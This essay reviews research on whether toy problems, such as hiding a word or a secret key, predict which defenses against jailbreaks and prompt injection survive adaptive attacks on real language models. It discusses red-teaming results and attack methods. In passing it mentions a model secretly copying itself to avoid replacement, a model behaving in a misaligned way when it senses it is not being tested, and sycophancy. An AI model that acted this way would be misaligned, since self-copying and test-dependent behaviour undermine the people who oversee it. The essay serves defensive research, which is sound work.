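Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, carried out a study of this kind on a different question, which of 25 collections of text makes the best training data for a language model. Developers usually try the options on small models and train a large one only on the winner, so they never learn whether another choice would have been better. Magnusson and colleagues trained models of 14 sizes on every collection, including the largest size, which had a billion parameters. They scored the small models by

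$$\text{decision accuracy} = \frac{\text{pairs that the small models put in the right order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

Twenty-five collections make 300 pairs. Results from models with 150 million parameters put about 80% of the pairs in the right order, compared with 50% by chance. This is encouraging for small experiments in general, but these differed from the large ones only in model size. A toy problem for defenses often changes the harm, the data and the attacker as well, so its decision accuracy could easily be lower.

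*Signal and Noise* (2025) helps explain why some tests predict better than others. It divides the spread of scores between models by how much one model's score fluctuates near the end of training. Across benchmarks, this ratio had a 0.79 correlation with decision accuracy. A test on which every model gets the same score can't predict a ranking, even if its questions are sensible. For example, the nearly perfect scores on ordinary questions in the Purple Problem are almost no help in identifying the best defense. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of a safety benchmark, adds that a test that has become too easy may still measure weaker models well.

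### What a pass or a fail is worth

Suppose that 10% of proposed defenses truly work, and that a toy problem passes 90% of those and 30% of the rest. Out of 1,000 proposals, 100 work and 90 of them pass. Of the 900 that don't work, 270 pass. The chance that a defense works, given that it passed, is therefore

$$P(\text{works} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{90}{90 + 270} = 25\%.$$

Among the 640 that fail, only 10 work, or 1.6%.

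A toy problem like this is useful for ruling out defenses. A company looking for working defenses could run expensive adaptive tests on only the 360 proposals that passed, instead of all 1,000, and still find 90 of the 100 that work. But deploying a defense because it passed would be reckless, since three out of four that pass don't work.

Other invented numbers give very different results:

| Defenses that work | Working defenses that pass | Other defenses that pass | Chance of working after a pass | Chance of working after a fail |
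|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 30% | 25% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 50% | 1% | 85% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 60% | 50% | 12% | 8.2% |
| 50% | 90% | 30% | 75% | 12.5% |
| 1% | 90% | 30% | 2.9% | 0.1% |

Suppose 10% of defenses work. A strict toy problem that passes half of the working defenses and 1% of the others is useful for approving defenses but bad for rejecting them. Only 5.3% of the defenses that fail it work, but that figure is low mainly because few defenses work to begin with, and a company that discarded every failure would throw away half of the working ones. A toy problem that passes 60% of working defenses and 50% of the others is useful for neither purpose, because its result hardly changes the initial 10% estimate.

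The last two rows apply the original toy problem to different groups of defenses. A defense that passes has a 75% chance of working if half of the proposed defenses work, and a 3% chance if one in a hundred does. So nobody can work out that chance from the toy problem alone.

Few real figures exist for the share of defenses that work. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one of nine configurations held against an adaptive attacker. That is 11%, close to the invented 10%, but the one that held was an output filter guarding known secrets, a task probably about as easy as looking for the word "purple". Nasr and colleagues broke all twelve defenses they tested, but they didn't choose them at random.

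The results of Ma and colleagues give a rough idea of how often a defense that passes a static test also holds up against an adaptive attack. On GPT-4o-mini, five defenses held the fixed attack to a very low success rate. An adaptive attacker, who could see only whether each attempt worked, then did better against all of them except Progent. So one defense in five, or 20%, held up, which is close to the 25% in the example.

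However, this count depends on what "works" means. The adaptive attacker raised the success rate against another defense, DRIFT, from 2.6% to 6.4%, still below the 7.7% it achieved against Progent. Progent did better if a defense fails whenever adaptation helps the attacker, but DRIFT did better if a defense fails whenever more than 7% of attacks succeed. Usefulness also matters. PIGuard stopped the fixed attack completely, but it reduced the agent's success at ordinary tasks by a quarter to a half. Researchers who choose a definition after seeing such results can make a toy problem look like a better or worse predictor than it is.

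### Why eight defenses aren't enough

Suppose that researchers rank eight defenses on a toy problem and then find that the top one comes sixth on the stronger system, while the other seven stay in the same order. The usual measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. If $d_i$ is the number of places that defense $i$ moved and $n$ is the number of defenses, then

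$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 30}{8 \times 63} \approx 0.64.$$

A single misjudged defense has lowered the correlation from 1 to 0.64. By the standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.9, so the toy problem could predict rankings very well or not at all. Of the 28 pairs, 23 are in the right order, which gives a decision accuracy of 82%. This is slightly higher than the accuracy of the small models in *DataDecide*, but it is much weaker evidence because it comes from only eight defenses.

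With 25 defenses, a correlation of 0.64 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3 to 0.8. With 100 defenses, the interval would be about 0.5 to 0.75. These figures assume that the defenses are reasonably independent. Eight versions of adversarial training would provide little more evidence than one.

Pass and fail verdicts need even larger samples when few defenses work. If 10% of defenses work, a random set of eight has a 43% chance of containing no working defense, and then the study can't measure what share of working defenses the toy problem passes. A set of 100 would contain about ten working defenses. If nine of those passed, the true pass rate for working defenses could still be anywhere from about 60% to 98%.

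Adaptive attacks on 100 defenses would take human experts a long time. The three reviews, which appeared over seven years, attacked 34 published defenses in total. AI agents could make a larger study feasible if they were good enough at attacking defenses.

### Exercises and real research code

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can break defenses for image classifiers without human help. It is the closest existing measurement of whether success on a simplified security problem predicts success on the real one.

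The benchmark has two parts. One consists of 51 implementations of defenses from research papers, with the code as released. The other has 24 exercises from a Google self-study course that reimplements real defenses in short, easy-to-analyze code. An agent breaks a defense if it reduces the classifier's accuracy to less than half of its ordinary level. The table gives the share of defenses that each agent broke. The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from an earlier version of *AutoAdvExBench*.

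| Agent | Exercises | Research code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

Someone who had seen only the exercises would have greatly overestimated how many real defenses these agents could break. They would also have judged Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 about equally good, although Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defenses. According to a summary written for the public, performance "doesn't transfer predictably" between the two settings.

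Most of the difficulty seems to come from ordinary engineering. In research code, the relevant part may sit among a thousand irrelevant lines, with little documentation. In the earlier version of the experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got only 31 of the 51 real defenses into a form it could work with. None of the agents broke any of the 16 defenses written for an outdated version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, because they kept calling functions that version doesn't have. The exercises leave out these obstacles, which have nothing to do with whether a defense is sound.

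The scoring may also explain part of the gap. The real set includes several forms of adversarial training, which often keeps accuracy under attack above half of its ordinary level, the threshold below which a defense counts as broken. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained kept just over half of its ordinary accuracy under the strongest attacks they tried, so it would count as unbroken. If some of the real defenses can't be broken in this sense, the agents could not have scored 100%, and their scores somewhat understate their ability.

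One of the two Sonnet models broke more of the exercises than the other (18 against 13) but fewer of the defenses in research code (6 against 11). This reversal is weaker evidence than it looks, because neither difference would be statistically significant if the results were separate samples. The difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 on research code is larger and harder to attribute to chance. All of these models are several generations old, and current ones would probably break more defenses in both sets.

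*AutoAdvExBench* measures attackers, so it can't show whether a defense that holds in a simple setting will hold in a realistic one. But it does reveal a danger in using AI agents to run the larger study. If an agent can't get a defense's code to run, the defense could appear to survive. The researchers would then record it as working, and a toy problem that had correctly predicted its failure would look wrong.

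### Do rankings of defenses carry over?

Several recent experiments compare the same defenses under static and adaptive attacks, which tests whether a ranking from the cheaper method survives the more realistic one. In the tests by Ma and colleagues on GPT-4o-mini, four of the defenses had these attack success rates:

| Defense | Static attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
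| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |

PIGuard fell from first place to third, while the other three defenses kept their relative order. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) reports a similar reversal between two training methods, ACT and BCT. On the open model GPT-OSS-20B, BCT did better in static tests, but adaptive attacks succeeded 57.4% of the time against BCT and 37.0% against ACT. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also reports that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against some of the best defenses in static tests, including PIGuard.

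*Goodhart's law* would predict this pattern, since developers tune their defenses on the static tests and the best scores may partly reflect that tuning. But not every comparison shows it. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) ran an automated search for attack prompts against each of seven defenses, then scored the defenses on the resulting prompts. The defense being scored accounted for 97.7% of the variation in how often attacks got through, and the search that produced the prompts accounted for 0.7%. Without one model that blocked nearly everything, the figures were 66.7% and 8.5%. The order of the defenses therefore hardly depended on which attack set was used. However, the result comes from a single run, and four of the seven defenses don't change what the attacker is attacking, so the searches had little to adapt to.

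Changing the model can also affect how well a defense works. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) tested defenses on 51 models other than the ones they were tuned on. A defense worked better when the new model behaved like the one the defense was tuned on than when the two came from the same company. Similar behavior may therefore be a better guide than a shared company when choosing a small model for a toy problem. But picking the most similar model beat picking one at random by only 1.4% or 3.8%, depending on the judge.

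There is more evidence about how rankings of models change between benchmarks. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested 13 open models on five safety benchmarks that all draw on AI companies' usage policies, scoring the responses to each set of prompts with each benchmark's scoring method. The safest and least safe models kept roughly the same rank throughout, but one in the middle moved across nine places. Changing the scoring method altered the results more than changing the prompts did. On one set of prompts, the share of responses counted as unsafe ranged from about 12% to 97%.

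Agreement also depended on the type of harm. The average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.84 for fraud and 0.29 for privacy. Khan and Hadfield-Menell suggest that benchmarks agree more about concrete harms than about those that depend on context. A toy problem with a clear-cut violation might therefore predict results better for fraud than for privacy. However, their study didn't include toy problems, and it ranked models instead of defenses.

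Desai and colleagues likewise found that safety benchmarks with the same stated subject often rank models quite differently. The scoring format, such as multiple choice or a language model acting as judge, predicted agreement between rankings better than the subject did. Two toy problems could therefore agree simply because they share a scoring method, which would make their results less independent than they seem.

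*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) was an early test of this kind for the bounded-perturbation problem. It checked whether robustness to artificial changes predicted robustness to natural ones. Robustness to small adversarial changes was most closely related to stability across similar frames of a video, where the real changes were also small. It had only a low correlation with performance on newly collected photographs.

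### Describing an action and taking it

All of these comparisons can miss a difference between what a model writes in a test and what it does when it can act. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, criticize tests that describe a situation and ask the model what it would do. An agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software that feeds it information and carries out its actions. They argue that answers to described situations are unlikely to represent how an agent built on the same model would behave, because the two differ in four respects:

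- **Inputs.** A test states the relevant facts in a few sentences, while an agent may have to infer them from emails, chats and files.
- **Outputs.** A test usually offers a few answers, while an agent can combine many tools in ways that nobody listed.
- **Interaction.** An agent's actions change its surroundings, which then affect what it does next.
- **Internal processing.** The model may process a short question differently from a long task.

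In one example, testers tell a model that its developer will replace it tomorrow and ask whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent actually facing replacement might see only a cheerful email about an upgrade, among messages about lunch and a fire safety policy. The model's answer is informative only if it can predict its own behavior and reports it accurately.

The argument gives a reason for doubt but can't establish how often answers and actions differ. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and the question open. Their criticism applies less directly to the Purple Problem, where the model produces the prohibited output instead of describing what it would do. It would apply if someone used results from the Purple Problem to predict whether a defense could stop an agent from deleting files.

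*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested part of this by giving six leading models the same safety questions directly and through three scaffolds. The main analysis was preregistered. Two scaffolds changed the average safety score by less than two percentage points. The third, which splits a task among several copies of the model, lowered the score by 7.3 points. That scaffold often removed the multiple-choice options when it divided up a question, so some of the drop came from the format of the test.

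The averages also hid large differences between models. With the third scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, while Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher. The models were still answering questions, so the experiment can't show what they would do with real tools. Gringras also estimated how reliably a combined score from the four benchmarks would distinguish the models, on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate was 0.251, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.879. The experiment already included more than 60,000 scored responses, and more responses from the same six models would do little to narrow that interval.

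## Should defense research start from toy problems or from deployed systems?

Nobody has run a large study of how well toy problems predict which defenses work, so researchers rely mostly on argument to choose where to start. Some want more small, clean problems because they find results on deployed systems too hard to interpret to build on. Others expect that people who work on small problems will spend years studying quirks that frontier models don't have.

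### Problems with definite answers

Rando and colleagues accept that research on attacks and defenses can aim to find weaknesses in real systems or to advance scientific understanding, and they ask researchers to state which aim a paper has. Getting a deployed chatbot to produce something dangerous can be worth reporting even if nobody can measure exactly how harmful the output is. To advance scientific understanding, they recommend studying formal sub-problems, where researchers can measure progress, compare methods and build on earlier results.

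They support this with case studies of six research areas, including unlearning. Unlearning originally meant removing the influence of one training example, so that the resulting model was indistinguishable from one never trained on it. That problem has exact solutions. Developers now want a model to forget everything about making biological weapons while remaining good at biology, but nobody can precisely define the boundary between the two subjects.

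The same example shows a risk in working on formal problems. Researchers solved the well-defined version of unlearning, but developers turned out to need a different one. Dangerous knowledge may be spread over thousands of documents, so removing every trace of one document achieves little.

Their boldest claim is that there is little hope for fuzzier problems without progress on formal ones. Read strictly, this doesn't fit recent history. Small changes to images still fool the best listed defense about a quarter of the time, yet the time the AI Security Institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to hours. Developers achieved this partly with text filters, which nobody could have tried on image classifiers.

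Rando and colleagues grant that newer models may be harder to attack on average but say that worst-case security has barely improved, since most models still produce harmful output under attack. There has been almost no progress if security means that no attack works, but a lot if it means that attacks take more effort. They also worry that layered, secret defenses prevent outsiders from testing rigorously, so some of the apparent gain may come from obscurity. Outside testers have since confirmed that some systems are much harder to break than others, but they still can't tell which layer is responsible.

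The paper first appeared in 2025 as "Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate". The version for ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference, has a blunter title, gives opposing views their own section and drops a paragraph about jailbreaks on closed systems. The core argument is the same and the newest references are from 2025, so the blunter title doesn't reflect new evidence. When that version came out, Rando and Carlini worked at Anthropic, whose filters are among the layered defenses the paper discusses.

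### A model that hides a key

Leo Schwinn and colleagues independently reached similar conclusions in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*. They point out that a typical jailbreak test combines a set of harmful requests, an attack aimed at a stand-in goal, and a language model that judges the output. Changing any of these can change the result. They suggest studying the parts separately, starting with narrow violations that a computer can easily detect, such as the use of slurs.

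They also propose training a model to withhold a secret key unless the prompt contains a particular hidden input. The attacker tries to get the key. This improves on an ordinary jailbreak test because the tester knows a successful attack exists.

When an attack on an ordinary model fails, it is hard to tell whether the defense is strong or the attack is weak. Image researchers could check by removing the limit on changes to the picture. If the attack still failed, something was wrong with the test. Schwinn and colleagues note that this check doesn't work for language models, because automated attacks often fail on them even with no limits. Researchers can instead test the attack on a model with a hidden key, where they know a successful input exists, so a failure means the attack missed it.

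Suppose that an attack program extracts the key from 30 of 100 such models. It has missed 70% of the weaknesses that were certainly there. A tester who thinks there is a 50% chance that a new defense is breakable then runs the program against it, and the attack fails. The chance that the defense is breakable falls only to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.7}{0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5} \approx 41\%.$$

This assumes that hidden inputs are as easy to find as natural jailbreaks, but they may be much harder to find. Ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form about $10^{47}$ strings. If only one of them works and near misses give no feedback, the attacker can only guess. Many different prompts can jailbreak an ordinary model, so a good attack could look weak in this test.

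Schwinn and colleagues raise several objections to their own position. Attackers of a deployed system face input filters, output filters and account monitoring, so success on a simple problem may create false confidence. Simple rewordings of harmful requests, such as a change of tense, once got past most leading models, and people rather than automated attacks found these weaknesses. Language also makes new defenses possible, such as output filters. Finally, models improve so fast that a solution for today's small models may soon be obsolete.

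They reply that simple problems should complement realistic ones, and that not every paper needs to address the whole problem. They also suggest that companies could provide models that hide a key, since outsiders don't know how commercial safeguards work. This may be their best idea, because if a company put its real safeguards around a harmless secret, researchers could score attacks exactly while keeping the model and the defenses realistic. The setup would suit tests of safety training better than tests of output filters, because a filter that knows the key can search for it, just as it could search for the word "purple".

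Schwinn and colleagues promised to revisit their arguments a year or more after publication, and one of their forecasts already looks doubtful. Reviews of image defenses had broken dozens of published methods, but Schwinn and colleagues thought the same was unlikely for language model defenses, because the models were so expensive to run and the attacks so inefficient. Later in 2025, Nasr and colleagues broke twelve language model defenses, although the cost of such attacks may still deter others. A trained language model generated some of the attacks. This supports the objection about fast progress, since more capable models can serve as stronger attackers even if nobody solves the search problem in isolation.

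### If it doesn't work on digits

Alex Cloud's *Omniscaling to MNIST* goes further than either position paper. Cloud recommends a mindset in which good ideas "omniscale", meaning that they work on models of every size and kind. Under this mindset, a method for powerful future systems should also work on MNIST's handwritten digits, and researchers should drop it if it doesn't. If it does, they still have to test it at a large scale.

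Speed is one reason for this rule. Cloud's sample code trains 256 classifiers of digits in parallel, each for ten passes through the data, in 15 seconds on one processor. The rule also helps weed out methods that depend on incidental features of today's language models, which future systems may not share.

Cloud's main evidence is the track record of experiments on MNIST, which helped establish several standard deep learning tools, including dropout and the Adam optimizer. They also contributed to three of Cloud's own safety projects, including the unlearning work. Gradient routing, a method for controlling which parts of a network learn from which data, passed its first test on MNIST within hours of its invention.

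Research on subliminal learning went in the other direction, from language models to a toy problem. Cloud's team found that GPT-4 could pick up a preference for a particular animal by training on unremarkable sequences of numbers that another GPT model had generated. They then tested digit classifiers to find out how widely this surprising result held. A similar effect appeared, which suggested that it was a general property of neural networks.

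A list of successes can't show how reliable the rule is. A fair count would include methods that worked on digits and failed later, like the detector that was the best of ten on MNIST and useless on photographs. It would also include good ideas that people abandoned because they failed on MNIST, but those are almost impossible to count because nobody tested them further.

Cloud acknowledges that the assumption behind the rule is false. Effective methods often exploit patterns specific to their subject, and language has structure that pictures of digits lack. Some important abilities also appear only in large models. The rule could miss defenses like Anthropic's filters, which were trained on data written by a language model. This approach has no obvious equivalent for a digit classifier, so someone who applied the rule strictly might have rejected one of the best defenses so far. However,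 Cloud also warns against deciding too quickly that an idea has no MNIST version.

The commenter who objected that MNIST is too easy notes that logistic regression, one of the simplest methods in statistics, can solve it. They expect many good ideas to start working only on harder tasks, and many bad ones to work only on easy datasets. Slightly harder datasets would take little more time to run, because most of the running time for networks this small is overhead. Cloud's position is close to this. Cloud writes that other simple datasets will do, and recommends collections of simple stories for work on small language models.

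Whether to screen ideas on a toy problem is partly a question of cost. Let $b$ be the share of ideas that work in the target system, $s$ the share of those that pass the toy test, and $f$ the share of the other ideas that pass. A toy test costs $c$ and a realistic one costs $C$. Testing every idea realistically costs $C/b$ per working idea found, while screening first costs

$$\frac{c + \left[bs + (1-b)f\right]C}{bs}.$$

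Screening is therefore cheaper whenever

$$c < (1-b)(s-f)\,C.$$

If 10% of ideas work, and the toy test passes 90% of those ($s$) and 30% of the rest ($f$), screening saves money as long as the toy test costs less than 54% as much as the realistic one. An MNIST experiment costs far less than that. But the commenter's objection is, in effect, that $s$ is low and $f$ is high. If $s$ is no higher than $f$, screening isn't worthwhile even when the toy test is free.

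The formula also leaves out the value of good ideas that the toy test rejects. That is reasonable if, as Cloud believes, there are far more plausible ideas than anyone can test, but it would be a serious mistake if only a handful of ideas could work.

*AIs at the current capability level may be important for future safety work* gives another reason to expect small experiments to matter. Once AI systems do most of the research, computing power may be scarcer than labor. Suppose an experiment requires running a large model a million times, and an AI researcher uses the equivalent of 1,000 runs to set it up. Spending 10,000 runs on setup instead would be worthwhile if the resulting experiment were equally informative but used a model that needs a hundredth of the compute. The total compute would fall from 1,001,000 runs to the equivalent of 20,000. The post concludes that methods with a principled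 reason to generalize from weak models to strong ones will look more attractive. However, the weak models in question are about as capable as the best models at the time of writing, so the argument is not about models as simple as digit classifiers.

### Practicing on the real thing

Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) argues for starting with large models. GPT-3, then the leading language model, seemed capable of giving better health advice than strangers on the internet, but by default it imitated them. Cotra proposed that researchers learn to close such gaps between what a model can do and what it does by default, instead of working in simple games and artificial grid worlds. Cotra argued that people get better at what they practice, and that working with large models would expose researchers to messy details and structural problems that are hard to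 foresee.

Cotra's goal was to make models more helpful, but the argument also applies to defenses against jailbreaks. The designer of a toy problem can include only the difficulties they have thought of. Li and colleagues gave human testers a chat window and half an hour, and the testers broke defenses that had looked nearly perfect against automated attacks.

In large experiments, it is hard to tell what caused a result because many things can change at once. If a chatbot resists more jailbreaks this month than last month, the cause could be new training, a new filter or an unannounced update. A toy problem can rule out most of these explanations.

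Even Cotra's main proposal, sandwiching, is artificial in one respect. People who know little about a subject try to train a model as well as experts could. The researchers deliberately leave available experts out of the training to practice for a time when models know more than anyone who could check them. As Cotra acknowledges, a company that just wanted a good product would hire the experts. The model and the task are realistic, and only the shortage of expertise is staged, much as a company could protect a harmless key with its real safeguards.

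Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Neel Nanda announced in December 2025, describes how a team that studies what happens inside neural networks lost faith in a well-defined objective. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into parts that people can hopefully interpret. It measured progress by how accurately those parts reproduced the original activity. The scores improved, but nobody knew what a given amount of error meant for safety. The team learned more from concrete tasks. For example, it had predicted that classifiers built on these parts would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this turned out to be mostly false.

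This is a warning for anyone who wants simpler and more measurable objectives, because reconstruction error is both. The team now chooses a real goal and then a "proxy task" that measures progress toward it. A proxy task is useful if success on it would make the researchers more confident that they were getting closer to the goal. On the Purple Problem, safety training that withstood every adaptive attack would meet this standard, since it would surprise most people in the field. The output filter succeeds by definition, so a perfect score for it would not add to their confidence.

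Google DeepMind is wary of research on toy models, tiny language models, and models deliberately trained to misbehave, because researchers can too easily end up studying quirks that don't generalize. It doesn't rule out such projects, but it wants a more convincing link to the real goal. Its leading example of research on a real system instead is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which at first showed no misaligned behavior on Anthropic's existing tests. When the researchers weakened the model's internal representation of being tested, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%. They could not have found this effect in a model too simple to recognize a test.

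Some critics think this approach gives up too much. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* says researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving the metric. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that curiosity drives the most important discoveries, and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would be useful. Another commenter replies that most progress comes from small steps.

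### Facts and purposes

Part of this dispute is about what research is for. A company about to release a chatbot needs to know whether people can break it, so its testers should attack the chatbot itself. Someone who wants to know why adversarial training generalizes badly needs a system where they can change one thing at a time. Rando and colleagues endorse both kinds of work, and Cotra supports research on games and grid worlds while preferring large models. They differ mainly over what the next researcher should do.

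Other disagreements are about facts, and evidence could settle them:

| Question | Favors toy problems | Favors realistic settings |
|---|---|---|
| Do good methods also work on small models? | Usually | Often only above a certain size |
| What is scarcer? | Time and computing power for tests | Good ideas |
| What will future systems be like? | Unlike today's language models | Larger versions of today's models |
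| Why are some deployed systems harder to break? | Mostly secrecy | Defenses that would survive disclosure |

The row about future systems comes from Cloud, who thinks the omniscaling mindset is less helpful if powerful AI comes from scaling up language models. Current models would then be good evidence about future ones, and there would be less reason to look for ideas that also work on digits. Two people could agree on every experimental result so far and still choose different starting points because they disagree about how powerful AI will be built.

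The argument about Newton and Darwin sounds like a disagreement over the purpose of research, but it also depends on whether many partial improvements can make AI systems safe enough. If they can, it makes sense to choose projects by how much they are likely to help within a few years. If safety requires a theory of intelligence that nobody has yet, choosing projects this way could prevent people from finding it. A company can choose between two jailbreak filters without knowing which is true.

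In defense research, it often makes sense to start with a failure in a realistic system and then build a toy problem to find its cause. Jain and colleagues did this by building attacks on their toy language that imitated known types of jailbreak. The limits of their explanation became clear only when Weng and colleagues examined larger models.
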